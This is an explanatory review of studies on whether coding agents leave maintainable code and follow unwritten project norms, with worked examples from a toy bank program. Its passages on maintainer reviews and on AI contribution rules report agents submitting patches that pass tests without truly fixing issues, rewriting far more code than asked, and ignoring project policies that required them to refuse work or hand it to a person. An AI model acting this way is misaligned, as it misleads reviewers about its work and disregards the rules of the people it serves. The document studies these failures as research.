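Twelve of the 16 comparisons favour the developers' code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7, which solved 117 of the SWE-bench Pro issues on the developers' code and 83 on its own code. Averaged over the models, the drop was 8.2 points for tasks that reorganise code, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

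In three comparisons the agent's own code was the better starting point, and in one there was no difference. These exceptions are very small. FeatBench has only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points amounts to one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points to two. On SWE-bench Multilingual, every difference is a single task. The pooled figures are more reliable, and they show no gap for GPT-5.

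### Why complexity did not predict the gap

Across all the runs, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases where an agent solved the issue on only one of the two versions. This was the developers' version in 64.3 percent of cases and the agent's version in 35.7 percent. The researchers then looked for features that separated the two groups.

Success on the developers' version alone was more likely when the agent's first step had changed how the code validates input or handles errors. Such a change multiplied the odds by 1.83, which would turn an even chance into about 65 percent. This outcome was also more likely when the second patch added more lines on the agent's version, and when the issue was easy. Differences in the first step's cyclomatic complexity, nesting, number of operators or number of lines did not help predict this outcome. All the features together explained only a small part of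 the outcomes.

Equally complex code can differ in how easy it is to maintain. Suppose the developers' `transfer` looks up the recipient's balance with `balance[dst]`, which raises an error if the account doesn't exist. The agent writes `balance.get(dst, 0)`, which treats a missing account as an empty one. The two lines are equally complex, and both versions pass the three original tests. The next task is to warn customers who misspell a recipient's name, so an agent edits the payment page to catch the error from `transfer` and show a message. This works with the developers' version, but the agent's version raises no error and puts the money into a new account under the misspelt name.

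The real cases are similar. In a C project, the developers' function returned zero when moving some data failed. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. In a TypeScript project, the agent added a `disabled` property to a menu option, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. The second patch left that change in place, and all nine follow-on tests failed.

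However, these changes do not explain most of the failures. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the developers' version worked and the agent's first step differed in more than style. The difference remained unchanged after the second patch in 85.9 percent of these cases, but it caused the failing test in only 20.6 percent, and most of the other failures remain unexplained.

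### Whether the two versions were equivalent

Patel and colleagues call the two versions functionally equivalent because both had the same results in step 3. Their own examples show that this claim is too strong, since a function that returns zero on failure behaves differently from one that carries on. Both versions passed the tests, but the tests never ran the inputs on which they differ.

So part of the gap comes from missing tests rather than poor maintainability. In the misspelt-recipient example, the agent's code was already wrong before anyone asked for a warning, and the follow-on task only exposed the error. `transfer_repeated` is a purer example of poor maintainability, because it behaves correctly but the next change to it is risky.

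The comparison also favours the developers' code for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. The follow-on tests came from a project built on that code, so they may depend on its particular errors and defaults. The agent worked from a description that may have left some of these out, and a second human developer given the same description might have made similar changes. The models may also have seen the developers' code in training. A stricter experiment would first compare the two versions on many generated inputs, using the developers' version as the reference, and continue only if their outputs matched.

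### What happens when the inherited code passes its tests

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

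Agents solved the later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. But in two thirds of the pairs, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task. In the remaining 647 pairs, where the agent's code passed all earlier tests, agents solved the new task only 1.4 points less often, and the 95 percent interval (−4.0 to +1.1) includes zero. If success also requires that all earlier tests still pass, agents did 2.3 points better on their own code, which could also be chance.

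This seems to contradict CodeThread, which kept only agent code that passed the old tests and still found a gap for three of its four models. But CodeThread had agents rewrite functions involved in the next issue, whereas more than a quarter of Pan and colleagues' later tasks were independent of the earlier ones. Pan and colleagues also used newer models and gave each earlier change its own hidden tests, which may have caught the kind of altered behaviour that the old tests missed in CodeThread. Nobody has run both designs with the same models, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

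Static measures were poor predictors in all the studies. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when the agent's code would make the next task fail. However, cases in which the next task succeeded only with the agent's version were more common when the code was simpler, or when the earlier changes were to functions that the next task also needed to modify.

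The most useful thing a reviewer can do with an agent's patch is therefore to test its behaviour more thoroughly, especially on invalid input. When agents started from code that failed earlier tests, only 1.9 percent of their runs ended with every test passing.

### Code that agents extend again and again

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write a program from scratch and extend it in three to eight steps. The 36 problems have 196 steps in total. Each specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose a design and build on it in later steps. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other programming languages, which is easy or hard depending on the first design.

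No agent completed any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier steps, at 14.8 percent of the steps.

The researchers also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. They weight each function *f* by

mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √(lines in *f*).

`transfer_repeated` has 19 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is about 52. If the rest of the program is ten functions, each with nine lines and a complexity of 2, their masses add up to 60, and the erosion is 52/112, or about 47 percent. With `transfer_shared` instead, the erosion would be zero. Because of the cutoff, a small change in complexity can change the erosion sharply, since a function with a complexity of 10 would also add nothing to it.

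Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, much like the repeated balance check, and never moved the shared code into its own function.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-written projects, where it rose in 53 percent of cases. The comparison is loose because the agents' programs were new and built in a few steps, while people had already maintained the other projects. The share of steps at which programs passed their core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start to 35.5 percent at the end, but the study does not establish that erosion made later steps fail, since those steps may have been harder. Asking GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code cut its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it then fully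 passed only 9.2 percent of the steps.

GPT-5.5 was still first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for SlopCodeBench in early November 2026, with older models behind it. Newer models led most of the company's other leaderboards, so probably nobody had submitted them to this one.

SWE-CI starts from existing projects instead. Its original 100 tasks span an average of 233 days of real development. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. The agents stop when the code passes the tests of the project's later version, or after 20 rounds. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a newer release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks.

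Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Chen and colleagues treat success in later rounds as a sign of maintainable code, but a more capable agent could also succeed despite messy code. The score alone does not show which explanation is right, and finding out would require a second run that starts from the developers' code.

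### Whether newer models write better patches

Each company's newer models scored higher on SWE-CI than its older ones, but that may reflect their skill at making changes more than the quality of the code they leave behind. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, July 2026) examined the patches themselves, comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on the 300 bug fixes of SWE-bench Lite.

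The newer models solved more tasks: Claude rose from 108 to 133 and DeepSeek from 79 to 133. To compare quality fairly, the researchers used only tasks that both the older and newer versions had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. CodeQL, a tool that searches for risky or poor code, found no difference between the two patches in 66 of the 71 Claude pairs and 52 of the 56 DeepSeek pairs. CodeScene, which scores how hard code is to understand, showed no clear improvement either. Processor time and memory use barely changed.

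These results are only weak evidence that quality stayed the same. Only five Claude pairs differed, so the CodeQL comparison could not have reached statistical significance even if the newer model had done better in all five. The patches were also very short, with medians of three changed lines for Opus 4.6 and six for Sonnet 4, which left little room for good or bad design.

The two tools also gave different results for the developers' patches. CodeQL flagged 50.5 percent of them as making the code worse, compared with 5.3 to 14.8 percent of the models' patches. CodeScene flagged 19.6 percent of the developers' patches, which is within the models' range of 15.8 to 26.3 percent. A reviewer who relied on CodeQL alone would conclude that the models write much cleaner patches than the developers do.

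### Whether agents and people need the same kind of code

In all these follow-on experiments, an agent made the later changes. Patel and colleagues left out human developers because recruiting enough of them was impractical. Yet *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people make 87.7 percent of the commits that modify agent-written code. Different things may slow down people and agents.

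Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether code that is easy for people is also easy for models. They asked models to tidy up 5,000 short Python programs without changing their behaviour, and checked the results with tests. They used CodeHealth, CodeScene's score, to divide the programs into healthy and unhealthy ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code worked on a sample of 1,000.

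| Model or agent | Still passed, healthy code | Still passed, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code | 96.2% | 94.8% |

All five medium-sized models in the study broke unhealthy code significantly more often than healthy code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the difference could have been due to chance, though their smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect. Claude Code's pass rates were also high partly because it made cautious changes, often only renaming variables and adjusting formatting. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score, and the programs came from programming contests, where few people care about maintenance.

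The results suggest that untidy code hinders strong models less than weak ones, but it may still be hard for people to maintain. A capable agent may find and edit all four balance checks in seconds, while a tired developer may miss one. If a team lets its code become so untidy that only a strong agent can handle it, the team will struggle when it switches to a cheaper model or has to fix an urgent fault by hand.

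Before merging, a reviewer can try a small follow-on task. For `transfer`, the likely next change might be adding a second currency. The reviewer can have a fresh agent session attempt it on a throwaway copy of the code, then check how many places the agent had to edit and whether the old tests still pass. To compare two candidate patches, the reviewer can run the same task on both, preferably a few times because single runs vary. If people will maintain the code, a colleague who has not seen it should read it and point to every place where the new currency would need an edit. With `transfer_repeated`, they would have to find all four checks.

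## Whether agents follow engineering norms that nobody wrote down

Reviewers often turn down code for breaking tacit norms, which appear in neither the task nor its tests. Suppose every function in the bank's project looks up accounts with a helper called `find_account`, which raises an error for an unknown name. An issue asks for payments to carry an optional note, and an agent submits this:

```python
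def transfer(sender, recipient, amount, note=""):
    if sender not in balance or recipient not in balance:
        return False
    check(sender, amount)
    balance[sender] -= amount
    balance[recipient] += amount
    notes.append(note)
```

The three original tests still pass, but a reviewer would probably object to three things:

- **The public interface changed.** Code elsewhere that calls `transfer(src="A", dst="B", amount=30)` now fails, because the agent renamed the parameters. The new names also depart from the project's style.
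- **Errors work differently from those in neighbouring code.** A caller that expects an error for an unknown account gets `False`, and may tell the customer that the payment went through.
- **The patch ignores an existing helper.** If the bank later changes how it looks up accounts, someone has to remember this function too.

An input-output test could have caught the first two problems, but not the third.

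Cognition describes a similar case in a C++ project. The task was to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING`, and print every warning through it. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the helper writes, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. The maintainer who wrote the grading criteria treated this as a reason to reject the patch.

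### Why agents might inherit norms, and why they might not

Agents have three ways to learn such norms. Models train on human code, most of which follows common conventions. They also train on people's ratings, and the raters may prefer tidy code. An agent also reads the project before it edits, and a model that has just seen ten functions call `find_account` is likely to call it in an eleventh. Agents scored level with developers on necessity, which suggests that they learn some restraint.

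Training on test results does nothing to preserve habits such as reusing an existing helper function, since a patch that duplicates the function scores just as well. It could even reward a worse habit, returning `False` instead of raising an error, because that makes the code less likely to crash during a test.

The evidence on code reuse favours those who doubt that agents follow unwritten norms. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that showing agents the full source of code from earlier turns barely helped. The researchers conclude that agents have the information but are not inclined to build on it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote more redundant code than people, yet reviewers reacted less negatively to agents' pull requests than to people's. If raters overlook duplication in the same way, training on their ratings won't discourage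 it.

None of this shows that training on tests wears good habits away. That would require comparing one model before and after such training.

### Four maintainers and 296 agent patches

Cognition cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as a reason to look beyond tests. In the main experiment, from March 2026, four maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by agents. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one works on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one works on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

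The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written it. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each refusal. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The main analysis counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as refused. This seems fair, because when maintainers checked failing patches for 27 issues in a side check, they found a valid patch for only one.

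Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68.

METR's published gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 58 percent of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23 percent:

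| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| After correction | 58% | 23 / 0.68 = 34% | 24 points |

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. On these averages, that share is 60 percent before the correction and about 40 percent after it.

The correction assumes that maintainers are as harsh on agents' patches as on human ones, and it rests on only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true human rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent, which would still leave a corrected gap of about 16 to 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

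Not all of the gap comes from tacit norms. The maintainers refused some patches because they did not fix the issue or because they broke other code, which are faults that better tests might have caught. They refused others for code quality, which included verbose code and ignoring the project's standards. The mix changed from model to model:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:** many more patches passed the tests, but the maintainers also found more that passed without fixing the issue.
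- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4:** the acceptance rate barely rose, but more of the failures were now only about code quality.
- **Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5:** most of the improvement was in code quality.
- **GPT-5:** its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, Claude Opus 4 had 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. Models with nearly the same test results can therefore differ a good deal in how well they follow norms, so norm-following depends on more than what the tests reward.

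METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after the first comments. Better prompts might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Test scores seemed to improve faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but this trend was smaller among the leading models of their time and reversed for scikit-learn. It is too weak to predict how today's models would do.

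### Newer models under maintainers' criteria

Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with current models. The nearest substitute is Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, for which maintainers wrote down the criteria they use to judge patches. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and the others cover matters such as readability. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

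According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the unstated expectations behind the benchmark include reusing existing abstractions, following the project's conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. The new version has more blockers and larger tasks:

| Model | Score on the new version (2.0) | Score on the old version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
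| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one, so a stricter standard can show a large gap between models that look similar under an easier one.

A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points, so these scores are not merge rates. The standard may also be higher than the projects' own, since the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged in 80 percent of the tasks. The scores also combine tacit norms with correctness, so they don't measure how often an agent fails on norms alone.

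One group of criteria rewards thoroughness. If the issue describes a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This can conflict with the norm against unrequested edits. An agent asked to make `transfer` reject negative amounts may find that `deposit` accepts them too. Some reviewers would want both fixed together and others would want a separate pull request for `deposit`, so a team should decide which it prefers before faulting an agent's choice.

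### Why projects reject or rework agents' pull requests

Records from real projects suggest a milder problem, partly because they are hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines 353 rejected and 364 merged agent pull requests from popular projects. Of the rejected ones, 35.7 percent had a visible fault, such as a failing test. Another 31.2 percent were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1 percent were rejected for no visible reason. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the agent broke a norm.

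Of the merged pull requests, 79.1 percent were merged with no visible feedback, and 15.4 percent needed a reviewer's comments or commits first. Reviewers commonly stepped in over missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions rather than the core of the change. This is consistent with agents getting the behaviour right more often than they follow the norms. But a merge without comment may reflect a hasty reviewer rather than good code.

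Other studies also found that many rejections have little to do with the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 38 percent of 600 rejected agent pull requests never got meaningful attention from a human reviewer, and only 22 percent failed because of problems in the code itself. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared agents with people and found seven reasons for rejection that applied only to agents. One was that the agent could not see information it needed, such as code in another repository. In the same sample, every pull request that reviewers rejected for its size came from an agent. Keeping a change small enough to review is another unwritten norm that tests do not measure.

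Review comments are more direct evidence than outcomes. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code outside the change. In one comment, a reviewer pointed out that another function was more commonly used to evaluate data in batches. Such references appeared in 6.5 percent of the comments, and the true share is probably higher because the search misses many. They were more common in larger projects. However, comments on people's pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, with no reliable difference.

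Data on merged changes also give little evidence that agents are generally worse than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. For the other three agents, the rates were indistinguishable from people's. But these rates are an imperfect measure of how well agents follow unwritten norms, because teams choose which tasks to give an agent and rarely undo a change merely because it duplicates a helper.

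### Norms in the project but not in the task

Whether an agent follows a norm depends partly on where it could have learned it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, collected 160 norms from six Python projects' documentation, settings, code and tests. They then checked which of these norms agents followed on 121 tasks. Behavioural norms concern how the program works, such as keeping its public functions compatible. Contribution norms concern what comes with the code, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries. Each task counts equally in the first three rows:

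| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural norms met | 96.5% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Contribution norms met | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Norms met that the task left out | 52.1% | 50.1% | 43.4% |
| Tasks with working code | 59.5% | 44.6% | 30.6% |
| Tasks with working code and every norm met | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

The last row makes the agents look worse than they are. Tasks had eight or nine norms on average, and an agent that meets each of eight norms two thirds of the time would meet all of them only 4 percent of the time. All three models are also small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

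The gap between the first two rows is more informative, because it suggests that agents pick up norms visible in the code they are editing but miss obligations recorded in another file. In one task, an agent extended a filter in the template library Jinja, added tests and updated the documentation. It passed all 171 functional checks but left out the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. However, many behavioural norms are also needed to make the feature work, so the high figures in the first row don't prove that agents pick up norms by reading the code.

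An agent can fail to follow a norm in new code even when the existing code shows it. In the text-encoding library Tiktoken, the fast encoder raises an error on certain malformed characters. The existing code catches that error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent kept this handling in the old path but added a new path that called the encoder without it, and all 18 functional checks passed.

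### Rules that only one team knows

Agents can learn general norms from public code, such as raising an error instead of hiding it, but they cannot learn a rule that exists in only one project this way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) quotes a maintainer who told an agent, "Don't edit this file at all". In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), a developer followed up an agent's work with a commit that only removed the full stop at the end of every function description. The agent might have inferred the rule about full stops from older descriptions, but nothing in an ordinary file shows that agents shouldn't edit it.

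*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined why agents fail on specialised projects. One task was to set up a document search engine. The project wraps each user's question in a fixed template before converting it to numbers for comparison, so the documents need the same template. The agent converted the documents without the template. Its code ran without errors but failed every test, and its reasoning gave no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

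Jiang and colleagues recover many of the unwritten rules by having an agent rewrite existing functions and compare the results with the real code. This suggests that such knowledge does not exist only in developers' minds, although they say it does. In this example, the template was in the code that handles questions, but nobody had written down that documents had to match it.

Business rules can be harder to recover. Suppose the bank's program crashes when a salary falls due on a public holiday. An agent fixes the crash with tidy code that passes every test and pays the salary on the next working day. The payroll manager rejects the patch because of an unwritten rule that salaries due on a holiday must arrive before it.

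Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose a way to stop such corrections from getting lost:

1. An expert corrects the output, and someone with authority approves the correction.
2. The agent adds the general rule behind it to a document of the project's policies, called a sketch, and repairs the code.
3. The corrected case joins an archive, and selected cases become regression tests.
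4. A person or a capable model checks the new outputs against the written rule as well as the tests.

The rule matters because an agent could pass a test for one holiday by handling only that date. Castle and Rubeck also distinguish rules that are missing from the sketch from rules that the code breaks. If the sketch already says that salaries go out before holidays, the agent repairs the code and leaves the sketch unchanged.

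In a trial of the method on a small invented application with GPT-5.4-mini, eight of 14 cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. Code that the agent then rebuilt from the finished sketch passed 17 of 21 new cases, compared with 14 for code built from the raw examples. A difference of three cases from one model is only weak evidence that written rules carry over better than examples do.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private company code, which ought to be a good test of whether agents follow local rules. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 percent of attempts. But the benchmark leaves out rules that exist only in people's heads, because anything its tests require must be stated or reasonably discoverable.

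### Finding out for your own project

A team's past review comments are a record of its norms. The team can test an agent on them without telling it what the reviewers said:

1. Collect 20 or 30 merged pull requests in which a reviewer asked for a change that the issue did not mention and the developer made it.
2. Turn each comment into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the patch look up accounts with `find_account`?" The developer's first version should fail it and the merged version should pass.
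3. Restore the project as it was before the pull request, without the later history, where the agent could find the answer. Give the agent the original issue and remove any hint of the comment.
4. Run the agent several times on each task. Have someone who did not set up the test answer the questions.

Recent private work is best, because a model may remember public code from training. For the bank, ten runs per comment might give:

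| Past review comment | Where the agent could learn the norm | Runs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error instead of returning `False` | Public code and neighbouring functions | 10 |
| Use `find_account` | Neighbouring functions | 7 |
| Add a line to the changelog | The contribution guide | 2 |
| Pay salaries before a holiday | Nowhere | 0 |

Ten successes out of ten are encouraging but not conclusive, since an agent that breaks the norm a quarter of the time would still succeed all ten times in about one of every 18 such tests. The other three norms are the ones to write down or check by machine.

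The test is unsuitable for comparing agents with people, because it includes only norms that a person broke in the first version. A fair comparison would also need norms from pull requests that drew no comments.

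## Giving the missing requirements to the agent

Once someone has spotted a requirement that the tests leave open, there are three ways to convey it to the agent. A developer can state it in the task, or a team can put it in an instruction file that the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The developer or team can also give the agent a check to run while it works. A model maker can train the model to meet the requirement without a reminder.

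Telling the agent a rule takes only a sentence, so it is worth doing even for a rule that matters for one task. Writing an automated check takes more work and makes sense when a team will need the rule again and a machine can test it. Training suits requirements that most projects share, such as security, because no model maker will train a model on one bank's rule about salaries and public holidays.

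### A stated rule and a separate test for it

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) measures how often agents follow a rule they have just read. It has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, each based on a real reviewer's comment requesting a change. A language model selected comments whose requests a test could check, then planted a bug in another project where the same request would make sense. Each task has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's rule.

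In one task, a program that exports data tables must raise an error for any data type it does not support. The functional test checks that an error occurs. The rule is that the error message must name the unsupported type, so the rule's test exports a column of complex numbers and looks for `complex128` in the message.

Such a rule is useful for the experiment only if some possible fixes obey it and others break it. To check this, the researchers ran the tests on four states of the code and kept a task only if the results matched this pattern. In the bank example, the rule is that an error about an unknown account must name the account.

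| State of the code | What a payment to the unknown account "Bb" does | Functional test | Test of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | Raises an error | Passes | Not part of the pattern |
| With the planted bug | Returns without an error | Fails | Not part of the pattern |
| Fix that breaks the rule | Raises "invalid account" | Passes | Fails |
| Fix that keeps the rule | Raises "no account named Bb" | Passes | Passes |

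The third row shows that a patch can fix the bug and still break the rule, and the fourth shows that a single patch can fix the bug and follow the rule.

In the main runs, the agents received the bug report and the rule in plain words but saw neither test. Four models made one attempt at each task. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 broke the rule, or about a third. The researchers then repeated the runs without the rule:

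| Model | Bug fixed, rule omitted | Bug fixed, rule stated | Bug fixed and rule kept, rule omitted | Bug fixed and rule kept, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Stating the rule raised the number of fully acceptable repairs from 360 to 423. It also seems to have made the tasks harder, since the number of fixed bugs fell from about 706 to 644. Some of that drop may be chance, because there was only one attempt per task. GPT-5.5 had the largest gain in acceptable repairs and fixed almost as many bugs as before.

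The three stronger models followed rules about telling a missing value from an empty one in 74 to 82 percent of their working repairs. They did worse, at 46 to 63 percent, when a rule required a fix to cover more than the reported failure. A developer who wants every function that moves money to reject negative amounts should therefore list those functions. The benchmark leaves out rules about naming, formatting and anything else its tests could not verify, so it doesn't measure how well agents follow an instruction such as "use `find_account`".

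### What a standing instruction file changes

Teams put lasting rules in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. These files do little to help agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 percent. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by more than 20 percent.

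*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs. The agents' near misses came from faulty design or coding, which more facts about the project would not have corrected. The study has only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

But the files do change how agents work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran it less often. An instruction file is therefore a reasonable place for requirements that tests don't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues advise limiting it to specific conventions and requirements that the project's other documentation omits.

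Most teams use agent instruction files for other purposes. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 14.5 percent of these files mentioned security, and the same share mentioned performance. In their own study, they checked whether real commits followed the instructions. They used a language model to turn individual instructions into small checking programs, and could apply 2,053 of these to at least one relevant commit by an agent. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of the instructions and never followed 37.3 percent.

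The split is probably less sharp than it looks, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. But it remained among instructions with at least five, 86 percent of which were still all or nothing. The checking programs are a bigger worry, since only 71 percent of a sample tested the instruction correctly. Still, a team can apply the same idea to its own file by picking a rule, looking at the last ten commits it applies to, and rewriting or automating the rule if the agent ignored it in all of them.

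The wording can matter a great deal. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks: every Python function that the agent adds or changes must carry a certain comment. They phrased the rule in four ways and counted the sessions in which every function complied:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
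|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add ..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without ..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A direct instruction worked better than a conditional one for all three models, but giving a reason helped one model and hurt another. The study tested only one sentence per style and one artificial rule, so the exact differences may not hold for other wordings or rules. For the bank, "Look up every account with `find_account`" is probably better than "Never look up an account without `find_account`".

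Agents follow rules that add a step more readily than rules that tell them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI. Without prompting, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted the policy, two agents disclosed their involvement in over three quarters of runs. But where the policy required an agent to refuse the work, three agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in 10 percent of runs. No agent handed a task to a person when the policy required it. These results are one more reason to restrict an agent's access to a production database instead of relying on a rule.

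Asking models to limit their edits works better, at least on short functions. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions, so the smallest repair was known. GPT-5.4 repaired one single-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60. The researchers measured excess editing as the share of the code that the model changed minus the share that the smallest repair changes. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Goel and colleagues, citing other work, report that asking for minimal edits barely helps on whole projects.

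### Feedback from properties

An agent that is given a rule only in writing has to notice for itself when it breaks the rule, unless a check in the loop reports the violation. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied what such a check should report. A model had one attempt to repair programs that had failed a test. In one version it saw the input, the expected output and the actual output. In the other it saw the same failure described as a violation of a general property. On the hardest programming-contest problems, the success rate was 28.1 percent before any repair, 32.0 percent with the example and 36.2 percent with the property.

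For `transfer_self`, the example might be "A pays 30 to A: expected a balance of 100, got 130". An agent could satisfy this example by treating a payment of 30 as a special case. The property version would be "No payment may change the total. When A pays 1 to itself, the total rises from 300 to 301." This version gives the agent a rule that covers every other payment too.

Their full system, PGS, builds on this result:

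1. One model writes a program from the problem description.
2. A second model derives properties from the same description and turns them into code. The system discards any property that contradicts the visible tests.
3. The second model generates varied inputs, and the system runs the program on them.
4. If several inputs break a property, the system reports the shortest one to the first model, which repairs the program. The cycle repeats up to five times.

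Hidden tests, which neither model sees, decide whether the final program is right. With Claude Sonnet 4, the success rates were:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 63.1% | 42.1% |
| Code-T, which generates example tests | 68.2% | 44.3% |
| Self-Debug, which has the model debug its own program | 72.8% | 49.9% |
| PGS | 75.5% | 55.9% |

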